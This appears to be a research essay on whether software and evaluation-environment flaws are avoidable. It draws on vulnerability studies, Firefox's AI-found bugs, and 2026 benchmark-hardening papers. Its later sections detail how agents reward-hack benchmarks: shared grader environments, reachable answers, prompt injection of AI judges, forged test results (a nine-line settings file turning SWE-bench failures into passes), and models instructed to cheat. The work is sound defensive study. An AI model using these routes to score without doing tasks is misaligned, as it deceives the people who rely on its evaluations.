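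Part of the gap probably comes from how the RAND study counted. Its yearly figure includes old vulnerabilities that other people had already missed in several rounds of searching. *Taking Stock* follows new reports, and for Chrome and Android more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within the first month. The RAND data also look less different when one follows exploits from discovery. Ablon and Bogart estimate that a quarter become public within about a year and a half, even though the average life is 6.9 years.

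Both studies miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a vulnerability once a fix is out, so Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the fix. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measured how often vulnerabilities became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find them and keep them secret.

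Both rates are rough stand-ins for the chance that a defender catches a flaw an attacker has found. They differ by a factor of almost four, but an attacker with 20 flaws would keep most of them either way, about 19 at RAND's yearly rate and about 16 at the Android rate.

Ablon and Bogart say that low overlap can mean that vulnerabilities are dense, so that another one usually exists, or that they are very hard to find, or both. This matters when someone repairs a test, because fixing one flaw leaves the agent plenty of others if flaws are dense, but may remove the only one it would ever have reached if they are scarce and hard to find.

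### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for flaws treats mistakes as independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose a designer copies one piece of code into all 200 places. The chance of any flaw is then 1 percent instead of 87, although a flaw would affect all 200 places. Differences between teams also lower the chance, but by less. If half of all teams make mistakes at a rate of 0.01 percent and the other half at 1.99 percent, the average rate is still 1 percent, but only about half of their environments will contain a flaw. Correlation cannot raise the chance of a flaw above *n* × *p*, so for careful designers it is at most 2 percent, however their mistakes are related.

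Searchers' findings can also be correlated, which helps a defender. Chauvin expects that an attacker and a defender who review the same code with the same AI model would find many of the same flaws. Human attackers reduce this overlap by looking at parts of a program that they know nobody has fuzzed. The designer of an evaluation environment might therefore benefit most from a review by the model that will take the test, provided that the model reports what it finds.

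Designers can also lower *p* by using a well-tested component instead of writing a new one, or by choosing a design that rules out a whole class of flaws. Lowering *p* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the chance of at least one flaw in 200 places from 87 percent to 18 percent. The gain is smaller if the searcher can switch to another class of flaws. Conference slides by Ablon, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, report that protections introduced around 2007 led exploit developers to switch from one type of buffer overflow to another.

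Cutting *n* works just as well. An environment with 20 places instead of 200 also has an 18 percent chance of a flaw when *p* is 1 percent. Designers can remove tools the task doesn't need, close network connections and replace an elaborate scoring formula with a simple one. But they can count only the places they have thought of. The team whose evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers, for example, would not have counted those computers.

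*q* is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on the agent as much as on the environment. For the earlier algorithms that missed the yellow mold trick in NetHack, *q* was close to zero. It also depends on whether an agent takes a route it is able to find. The agent may not, because its developers trained it to avoid such routes or because the honest solution is easier. A figure measured on last year's model may therefore be too high or too low for this year's.

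Repeated runs of one model aren't fully independent either. Suppose one model in 1,000 always takes the exploit and the rest never do. The average rate is 0.1 percent, but running one model chosen at random 1,000 times still gives only a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the exploit, compared with 63 percent if the runs were independent. Real models fall between these cases because they vary their attempts but tend to return to the same ideas.

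Step 4 is therefore sound for an environment with hundreds of places where an error could occur, a 1 percent error rate and an agent that makes thousands of varied attempts. It is wrong for a small environment that careful people have built from tested parts, where the formula gives a 98 percent chance of no flaw. Failure is not inevitable for a particular team, but it is close to inevitable for a whole field, because 1,000 environments with a 2 percent chance each will contain about 20 flawed ones. One would therefore expect a steady supply of reports about silly exploits even if most designers did their work well, so these reports are weak evidence about whether any particular team did.

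## Has software security shown that ordinary vulnerabilities are unavoidable?

Step 6 of the argument relies on the fact that programmers have known about the common kinds of vulnerability for decades, yet large programs still contain them. People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from this, and only some of those conclusions would excuse the designer of a flawed evaluation environment.

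The strongest argument that ordinary vulnerabilities are unavoidable is that the supply never runs out. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) examined public vulnerability data and could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, took this to mean that the supply of security bugs seems "practically inexhaustible". Its rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of finished industrial code, which would put thousands in a product with tens of millions of lines. If fixing bugs barely slows the discovery of new ones, patching a program after release does little to make it more secure.

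### Do repairs use up the supply?

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested the claim on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. If flaws kept turning up at a constant rate even there, they would presumably do so in less careful projects too. The researchers collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched old versions of the source code to find when each one was introduced.

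Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present when the study began, even though the developers had done an extensive security audit shortly before. People needed at least 2.6 years to find half of these old flaws. Both facts support the idea that ordinary flaws survive careful review.

But the old flaws were running out. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also fitted a statistical model of how programs become more reliable as people repair them. The model estimated that people were finding one old flaw every 20 days at the beginning and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that they had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws, leaving about 42 in the code.

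These figures are rough. Only one of the seven models the researchers tried fitted the data well. They also had no measure of how many people were looking for flaws, so part of the drop could be due to fewer people searching. When an outside supplier repaired several flaws in one update, the researchers had to count the update as a single flaw, which could make the supply of flaws seem to shrink faster than it did.

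*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. Both became less vulnerable, but the study found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Developers on both projects also tended to make similar mistakes, especially in managing memory. The improvement therefore seems to come more from removing old flaws than from making fewer new ones.

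Code that nobody changes can therefore run out of vulnerabilities. Most programs do change, though, and 53 of OpenBSD's 140 flaws came with versions released after the study's starting point.

### Old flaws in well-searched code

A more recent example of persistence comes from Firefox, where the bug reports that Mozilla published in 2026 include one flaw that was 15 years old and one that was 20. The older flaw was in the code for XSLT, a language that converts documents from one format to another. Firefox stored entries in a table and kept the memory address of one of them. If a document made the lookup function call itself at the wrong moment, the browser rebuilt the table, freed the old memory and kept using the old address. This mistake, called a use-after-free, is among the best known in C and C++, the languages used for most large systems programs.

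The 15-year-old flaw, in the code for a label on web forms, was harder to reach because triggering it took a careful combination of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. As with the Firefox table bug, its cause fits step 1 of the argument, but the way to trigger it hardly does.

Firefox's support releases give a better idea of how common old flaws are than two striking cases can, especially since Mozilla says its choice of examples was somewhat arbitrary. Mozilla maintains some older versions of Firefox for years, adding fixes but few new features, so a flaw it fixes there was probably in the code when that version came out. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* reports 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, which came out in October 2026, and 80 in the accompanying update to the support release based on Firefox 115, which came out in July 2023. If the 80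 are among the 167, almost half of the flaws had survived for more than three years in one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

### Ruling out a whole class

Developers can also stop a kind of mistake from entering the code. The best-documented case is memory-safety flaws in Android, Google's phone operating system. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of a memory buffer or keep using memory it has already freed. An attacker who influences what lands in that memory can sometimes take over the program. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could make these errors, and the finished program checks for much of the rest as it runs. Programmers can suspend some of the rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4 percent of Android's Rust code.

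The Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the share below 20 percent for 2025.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, while its estimate for Rust is 0.2. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF that developers caught before release. Even if they had missed it, attackers could not have exploited it, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with pages the program cannot access.

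One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such flaws occur at random, one in 5 million lines is consistent with a true rate between about 0.005 and 1.1 per million. Even the highest rate in that range is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A more serious objection is that most of the Rust code is young, and the OpenBSD study shows that flaws can take years to surface. But even if nine out of ten of the Rust flaws are still undiscovered, the rate would be about 2 per million lines, or one five-hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

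Ozment and Schechter counted 6.6 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines of OpenBSD, about 150 times fewer than the figure of 1,000. OpenBSD's developers may have been more careful, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in how hard people searched and what they counted as a vulnerability. A published density depends on the search as well as the code, so using one as the error rate in the formula for the chance of a flaw raises the same problem.

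Vander Stoep reports that prevention on this scale saved work. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in code review than changes in C++, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These are Google's own numbers, and the company has invested heavily in Rust. It compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer, although the harder jobs may still have stayed in C++. If the figures are roughly right, using Rust for new code added little work or even reduced it. Replacing old code is harder, and Mozilla, which helped to pioneer Rust, says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

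Rust removes one class of flaw. A reward formula that measures the wrong face of a brick would be just as wrong in Rust.

### A falling share and a falling count

Android's percentages don't by themselves show that its code has fewer memory-safety flaws. Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities in one year, 76 of which are memory-safety flaws. If memory-safety flaws stay at 76 while other vulnerabilities rise from 24 to about 240, the memory-safety share also falls to 24 percent, even though the system has become much less secure.

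Google reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android, and not only their share of the total, has fallen over the longer term. It had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. In 2023, a year with unusually many reports, the count rose slightly while the share kept falling. If 36 flaws made up 24 percent of the 2024 total, Android had about 150 vulnerabilities that year, and about 114 of them were of kinds that a memory-safe language does not prevent. The 2025 figure is also a share, so it doesn't show whether the count fell further.

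The count could fall even though most of the code was still in the unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, because people keep finding and repairing them. If the lifetimes of vulnerabilities follow an exponential distribution with an average of *λ* years, the fraction still in the code after *t* years is

exp(−*t*/*λ*)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has about 14 percent of the flaws it started with. This matches Google's estimate, based on vulnerability lifetimes in Android and the Chromium browser project, that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source programs give a factor of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 4.1 years.

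Google used the 2.5-year average to simulate a program that doubles in size every six years while its developers shift new work to memory-safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, the unsafe code kept growing but also got older, and memory-safety flaws had dropped sharply by the final year. A team can therefore improve a large, flawed program a good deal by changing only how it writes new code.

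The formula is less reliable for very old flaws. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 3,000 would last 20 years. With an average of 4.1 years, about one in 130 would, so a few survivors are unsurprising in a program that has had thousands of flaws. But researchers can measure lifetimes only for flaws that have been found, so a flaw that no existing method can detect doesn't enter the average until someone invents a better method. Ozment and Schechter could not fit an exponential curve to the OpenBSD data. The curve is better evidence of how quickly people find the flaws their methods can detect than of how many flaws remain.

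### Designs that hold under attack

A drop in reported flaws can mean that people stopped looking. A capable searcher's failed attack on a design is better evidence that the design is secure, and Mozilla has described such a case.

Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process that is supposed to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. Some of the browser's own privileged code is written in JavaScript, where an object that lacks a property takes it from a shared object called a prototype. Altering a prototype can therefore change the behavior of many other objects. Security researchers had escaped the sandbox this way several times. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that code could no longer alter them, instead of repairing each route separately. Its engineers later read the logs of AI models searching Firefox for flaws and saw many attempts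 to escape this way, which the frozen prototypes had stopped.

The models still found other ways out. One flaw in Mozilla's sample was a gap in the code that checks values as they leave a second sandbox, which Firefox uses to contain third-party code. Clubic counts 13 more sandbox escapes among the fixes in Firefox 159. Freezing the prototypes permanently closed one kind of route, but an attacker can look for a different kind.

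seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and it has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 a team at the Australian research center NICTA completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code has no buffer overflows, so ordinary flaws are avoidable in at least one useful program.

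The team had to assume that the hardware worked correctly, that the compiler translated the C code faithfully, and that a few hundred lines of assembly code were right. The proof took far more work than writing the kernel did, which is why nobody has done the same for a whole browser. The proof also shows only that the code matches its specification. If Popov's team had specified that a brick counts as grasped once its bottom face is high enough, a proof could have confirmed that the reward code met that specification, and the arm would still have flipped the brick.

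### What AI search found in Firefox

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox developers admit that they had long thought it unrealistic to reduce exploits to zero. They aimed to make attacks so expensive that only opponents with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

In early 2026 Mozilla began searching Firefox for vulnerabilities with AI models from Anthropic. The first round, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the other 152, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, partly with Mythos and other models and partly with older methods such as fuzzing.

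Most attacks on Firefox need several flaws in a row to get past the sandbox and other layers, so an attacker could not necessarily have used a highly rated flaw alone. Mozilla generally bases its ratings on how the program crashes, without building an exploit, and treats every serious memory error as potentially usable. Still, Mozilla had spent years hunting for these kinds of flaw, and it says that a single one would have been a red alert in 2025.

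The result supports both sides of the dispute. A professional security team had missed hundreds of serious flaws, so the flaws are poor evidence of carelessness. But once the tools improved, the same organization removed them within months. More than 100 people contributed code, which is a large but feasible effort for a browser maker.

Mozilla also reported that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. This supports step 1, since the models were finding more flaws of kinds that people already understand. Mozilla thinks this will last because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they can reason about. But it sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs will become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

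Mozilla's announcement concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. Any program of finite length has a finite number of defects, so the important question is whether developers remove them faster than they add new ones. Two weeks later, Mozilla said more cautiously that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Its file-by-file search was still largely limited to places that people or automated signals had picked out. It also planned to scan each code change as developers submitted it, to address new flaws as well as existing ones.

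### The counts since September

Later releases show that Firefox was still far from free of vulnerabilities, but a change in how Mozilla records its fixes makes the releases hard to compare. Mozilla publishes fixes as numbered entries in CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 155* (2026), dated September 1, has 29 entries. Four are bundles of bugs that Mozilla found internally, listed without a count of the bugs in each. The three bundles in Firefox 150 contained 316 bugs in total. The other 25 entries in the Firefox 155 advisory credit individual reporters, who had found ten high-impact flaws that were still in the browser more than four months after the Mythos release.

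By October 13, Mozilla was listing each memory-safety bug separately instead of bundling them, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, had 167 entries. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), a Turkish technology report, warns against comparing that number directly with earlier releases. The newest figure is 110 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 161, released on November 24, according to International Business Times Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* (2026).

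| Period or release | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical month of 2025 | 20–30 | security bugs fixed |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | security bugs fixed |
| April 2026 | 423 | security bugs fixed |
| Firefox 155, September 1 | 29 | catalog entries, 4 of them bundles |
| Firefox 159, October 27 | 167 | catalog entries, memory-safety bugs listed singly |
| Firefox 161, November 24 | 110 | vulnerabilities fixed |

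The jump from 29 to 167 is therefore partly due to the new counting. The monthly bug totals are a better comparison for the autumn releases. Since September, Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks, so 110 fixes in one release is a pace of more than 200 a month. That is roughly half the peak in April and still far above the pace of 2025. The decline may mean the old flaws are running out, but the number of fixes also depends on how hard people search and how quickly engineers can write repairs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of catalog entries alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies do not have to list the flaws they find themselves. They also say Mozilla is still using leading AI models to look for bugs.

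Tamindir attributes 102 of the Firefox 159 entries to Mozilla, 24 to independent researchers and 41 to OpenAI, including 34 to an AI agent called Codex Security. OpenAI's 41 reports were all of flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. So six months after the Mythos release, a different searcher could still report dozens of serious flaws that were unfixed in the current version. Judged by the overlap between searchers, Firefox had not yet reached the point where the defender has found nearly everything an attacker would.

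Chauvin guessed that defenders have now found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs Mythos reviewed. One reason he gave is that nobody had searched most of these programs properly before, so Mythos could find the easy flaws. The other is that he thinks most vulnerabilities are easy to spot for someone who is looking for them and happens to be reading the right code. He concluded that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did.

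Chauvin's guess now looks too high for Firefox. Mozilla fixed about 550 security bugs in the browser from February to April 2026. If those were 70 to 80 percent of the total, between 140 and 240 would have remained. Mozilla fixed 277 in Firefox 159 and Firefox 161 alone, and it released many other versions before and between those two. The comparison is loose because it counts bugs of every severity. Some of the later fixes may be for flaws that Mythos had already found in the spring, or for flaws in code written since. Chauvin was also estimating an average over many programs, and Firefox could be an exception.

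Chauvin named some exceptions to his rule that flaws are easy to spot, and they may explain part of the gap. One was the use-after-free, where the mistake comes from the order in which distant parts of a program act, and no single line looks wrong. By Clubic's count, 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 were of this type. Although this type of flaw is well known, individual cases remain hard to find. Memory-safe languages largely prevent them.

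### From a repair to a protected user

Finding a flaw protects users only after the fix is installed on their machines. Chauvin notes that about 48,000 vulnerabilities were published in 2025, that many organizations have tens of thousands of unfixed instances on their systems, and that they often take weeks to install a fix. Some industrial equipment and household devices never receive updates. Attackers can also use every published fix to locate the original flaw. Chauvin therefore expects AI search to favor defenders in the long run but to leave many users exposed in 2026 and 2027.

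Experiments from October 2026 suggest that this worry is justified. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between mid-September and late October. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, at least with the prompts and budget the team used. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second vulnerability that was not yet public, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. According to Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla now plans to time some fixes so that clues to flaws in different layers of defense are less often public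 at the same time.

Attackers had made little use of AI-discovered flaws by mid-2026. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. That is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The rate may rise, because evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public and the largest AI searches started only in April and May.

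Repairs can also fall behind discovery. Anthropic said that Claude had produced 23,019 findings in its search of other people's software, but its public list never grew beyond the initial 1,611 entries. VulnCheck found that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. When AI makes flaws easier to find, much of the work shifts to the people who have to confirm each one, then write and deliver a repair.

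### How much of "unavoidable" is left

OpenBSD's record shows that repairs can make a difference, and Android's shows that a common class of flaw need not stay common. seL4 shows that, within its assumptions, a useful program can be free of ordinary flaws. But a large program that many people keep changing, using ordinary tools at ordinary cost, will probably contain some mundane flaws at any given time, even if those people are skilled and careful. Firefox contained such flaws in 2025, and it probably still did in November 2026, after the most intensive search in its history.

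This version supports step 4 of the argument for large environments, because their designers can expect flaws they cannot name. It gives less support to step 5, because a flaw is unavoidable in this sense only for a given budget, set of tools and date, all of which can change. The programmer who wrote Firefox's XSLT code twenty years ago could not have chosen Rust, which did not exist in usable form. A team that writes a new file parser in C++ today does have an alternative, since Chromium's developers have replaced their parsers for images, fonts and a common data format with memory-safe ones. The same use-after-free could appear in both programs and look equally simple afterwards, but today's team would have a much harder time arguing that it could not have prevented the bug.

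## What mistakes let agents score without doing the task, and did the fixes hold?

Software security provides only indirect evidence about evaluation environments, but in 2026 several teams gathered direct evidence by auditing the environments and trying to repair them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, an AI system that searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing its tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks, had a second AI agent patch the flaws, and ran it again on the patched versions.

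### Eight kinds of mistake

Wang and colleagues started from cases of reward hacking that other people had reported and sorted the causes into eight flaw classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader runs or reads.
- The agent can reach the answers, for example in a file or at a public web address.
- The grader runs text from the agent as program code.
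- An AI model judges the answer, and the agent can slip instructions to the judge into what it writes.
- The grader compares text so loosely that an answer listing every likely possibility passes.
- The scoring code has a logical gap, such as a path that awards a pass without checking anything.
- The grader relies on test results or log files that the agent could have written.
- The agent has powers the task does not need, such as administrator rights or open internet access.

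All of these are ordinary mistakes. In one of their examples, a scoring function in the FieldWorkArena benchmark checked that the last message came from the agent but ignored what it said. Several of the classes are mistakes about a trust boundary, the line between the parts of a system that the agent can influence and the parts whose output the grader relies on.

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, had such a mistake in its grader. The agent gets a bug report from a real open-source project and has to change the code to fix the bug. The grader applies the change in a container, a sealed-off software environment, then runs the project's tests there and reads the results.

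The designers anticipated that an agent might rewrite the tests, so the grader restored the official test files before running them. But it left other files that the agent had created, and the testing tool automatically loads a certain kind of settings file, whose code can change the results the tool reports. Wang and colleagues used nine lines of such code to turn every failure into a pass without changing any tests.

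Like the cap on row counts in Firefox, the restored test files suggest that somebody had thought about this kind of problem but missed one instance of it. The grader had to run the agent's code to find out whether it worked. The avoidable mistake was accepting a report from a place where that code could rewrite it.

### What the audit found

BenchJack guides Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through three stages. In the reconnaissance stage, Claude Code reads the benchmark's code and works out how scoring starts, where the answers are and where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. In the flaw scan, it checks for each of the eight classes of flaw, using conventional code scanners to help, and records each flaw's location and the tasks it affects. In the last stage, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it.

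The rules kept the exploits close to real test conditions. Each exploit had to go through the benchmark's official entry point with an ordinary agent and use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. BenchJack could not alter the benchmark beforehand.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which has several kinds of task, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks and none of the other 603.

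The 219 flaws are those the auditor reported, and the ten exploits confirm only the ones they used. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the program standing in for the agent also answered the grader's calls to its AI judge, which a real agent could not normally do. Wang and colleagues say that they did not show models using these exploits in ordinary runs, and that a model might find some of them hard to create.

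Agents cheat much less successfully when they cannot read the grader's code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 terminal tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands. The models saw only the task description and cheated successfully on 323 tasks (16 percent). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22 percent) from an audit with the same three models and the same total of 3,632 cheating runs. The whole difference comes from the Terminal-Bench family, a group of overlapping benchmarks, so the two papers probably counted duplicate tasks differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the estimate is 13 of 89 tasks in the first paper and 47 in the second.

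Most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and the near-perfect scores came mainly from those that affected every task. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, failed because all 500 shared one grading procedure with one bad assumption. A reviewer who had examined that procedure closely would have protected the entire benchmark. Step 2 of the argument, the claim that an environment has too many places to check, therefore explains the single-task flaws much better than the largest failures.

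### One round of repairs

In the repair experiment, a second agent, also running on Claude Code, received each exploit with the list of flaws and patched the benchmark. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, so a team that only reran them would have concluded that nearly every benchmark was repaired.

BenchJack audited the patched versions again and built new exploits. These passed less than half as many tasks as before on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena.

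| Benchmark | Main mistake | Tasks passed before patches | Tasks passed by a new exploit after patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | shared environment, results the agent could write | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | answers within reach, gaps in scoring | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | shared environment | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | shared environment | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | results the agent could write | 100% | 80% |
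| NetArena | agent's text run as code | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | shared environment, results the agent could write | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | agent's text run as code | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | results the agent could write | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | answers within reach, loose text matching | 100% | 6% |

Many patches blocked a particular exploit without fixing the flaw behind it. OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer, includes some impossible tasks where the right response is to declare failure. An agent that immediately declared failure on every task passed 30 of them. The patch required at least three other actions first, but an agent that waited three times and then declared failure still passed 29. The grader never checked whether the agent had any reason to think the task was impossible.

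The patch for SWE-bench Verified rejected any change to a file whose name was on a list of dangerous names. BenchJack's next exploit put its code in a file that was not on the list and passed 400 of the 500 problems. Most of the other 100 came from the Django project. The grader read Django's results with separate code, which the patching agent had also tightened.

### Bugs to patch and designs to undo

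Wang and colleagues conclude that the worst flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". An agent with administrator rights in the container where the grader runs can replace any file added as a defense. The Terminal-Bench patch put secret random markers around the test output so that the agent could no longer imitate it from outside. But the agent could still replace the program that ran the tests, and the forged results then appeared between the genuine markers.

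They found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the grader read came from something outside the agent's control, such as another user account, process or container. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are a useful comparison because they test similar skills. The patches for Pro made the agent's workspace read-only during testing, closed the network and moved the program that reads the results out of the container. The new exploit passed 23 percent of Pro's tasks, compared with 80 percent of Verified's.

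Pro's figure is less reassuring when broken down by language. The new exploit passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks, or 64 percent, and none of the 465 tasks in other languages. The agent could no longer tamper with the program that read the log, but that program still accepted lines that the agent's code could print.

MLE-bench, which uses old machine-learning competitions, is a harder case for the theory. The patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, as the theory recommends, but the new exploit still won 74 of 75 competitions. The benchmark's private test questions came from competition data that anyone can download, so an agent with internet access could look up the labels. Separation protects the grader's results, but it does not stop an agent from finding answers that are already public.

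Wang and colleagues then repeated the patch-and-attack cycle for three rounds on the four benchmarks where the first patches had worked. They say hackable tasks fell from near 100 percent to under 10 percent, although AgentBench started at 33 percent. OSWorld and WebArena reached zero. They attribute the success to these four having no fatal design flaws, but they had selected the four by how well the first patches held. The result is therefore not evidence that someone could have identified the repairable benchmarks in advance.

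### What "unhackable" means

The BenchJack paper calls OSWorld and WebArena "unhackable" after the third round. The same kind of coding agent had attacked and defended, so a score of zero means only that this auditor found nothing more. An attacker built on a different model might look elsewhere. The instructions also told BenchJack to build an exploit that worked on as many tasks as possible, so flaws confined to one task could easily survive. But BenchJack could read all of the benchmark's code, which gave it an advantage over most agents under test.

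A patch can also reduce cheating by making the test unusable. One OSWorld patch gave a score of zero on every task whose expected answer came from the machine the agent controlled. This prevents cheating on those tasks, but honest solutions score zero too. Wang and colleagues report how often exploits passed the patched benchmarks, but not how often honest solutions did.

Zhong and colleagues addressed both problems with three agents. A hacker attacks the grader, a fixer patches it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that real solutions still pass. For Terminal-Bench, all three ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out the final attacks. After the fixes, the success rate of an attacker given descriptions of publicly known exploits fell from 62 percent to zero on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, but only from 50 to 39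 percent on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks.

Shared code probably explains much of the gap. KernelBench's tasks share one grader, so a good fix for one task works for all of them, and the final tests used a single task to represent them all. Most terminal tasks have their own tests. One task in the SETA collection required the agent to install a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed without doing this in three ways, and blocking one left the others open. They installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

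Zeng and colleagues tested the distinction between patches and design more directly. They first moved the grader into a separate container that received only the agent's output files, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a relatively weak model. Three stronger models made the final attacks, and an AI judge decided which passes were cheats. The figures below are for the strongest of the three, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

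| Version of the tasks | No help | Told about known exploits | Able to read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grader moved, no repairs | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repairs, grader not moved | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Grader moved, then repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Each figure is the share of attempts in which the model passed by cheating. Moving the grader worked far better than repairs alone against known exploits, which supports the claim that some flaws need a change of design. But it hardly hindered an attacker that could read the grader's code. Terminal-Bench had been one of BenchJack's worst cases, with 95 percent of its tasks still exploitable after patching, so a fatal design flaw in a benchmark need not be permanent.

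The remaining risk is concentrated in a minority of tasks. If each unaided attempt had a 12.1 percent chance of breaking any given task, three attempts would break about a third of the tasks. They broke only 17.6 percent, so successful attempts often broke the same tasks.

Moving the grader to a new container is not enough to prevent cheating. In one task, which asked for a bug fix in Astropy, a library for astronomers, the new container received a copy of the agent's whole working folder, including tests that the agent had replaced. After the fixer allowed only the corrected file to be copied, the hacker tampered with the function that compared results, and then with that function's replacement. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests or ended the run early. After the repairs, Opus 5 tried three times to cheat on the task while able to read the grader's code, and failed each time.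 All three attempts succeeded on a version that had been repaired only once, after a batch of attacks on the separated grader.

Across all 102 tasks, the advantage of repeated repair was smaller. The grader-reading attacker still succeeded 72.5 percent of the time after the best single repair, compared with 63.1 percent after repeated rounds. Progress also slowed, with the first two rounds cutting the rate by 19 points and the last five by only 4. Part of the difficulty is that testing a program requires running it, which gives the agent's code some opportunity to interfere.

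The KernelBench results show even more clearly that whether a fix holds depends on the attacker. After Zeng and colleagues hardened the benchmark, Opus 5 never managed to exploit it, either without help or with hints about known exploits. When it could read the grader, it succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts. A designer who reported only the failed attempts would call the repaired benchmark secure.

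Zhong and colleagues argue that the lower figure is the relevant one because an agent under test normally sees only the task. That is reasonable for a private test, but the higher figure is the safer guide for public benchmarks, because their graders are also public and a model may have read them in training or be able to find them online.

### Would a checklist have caught them?

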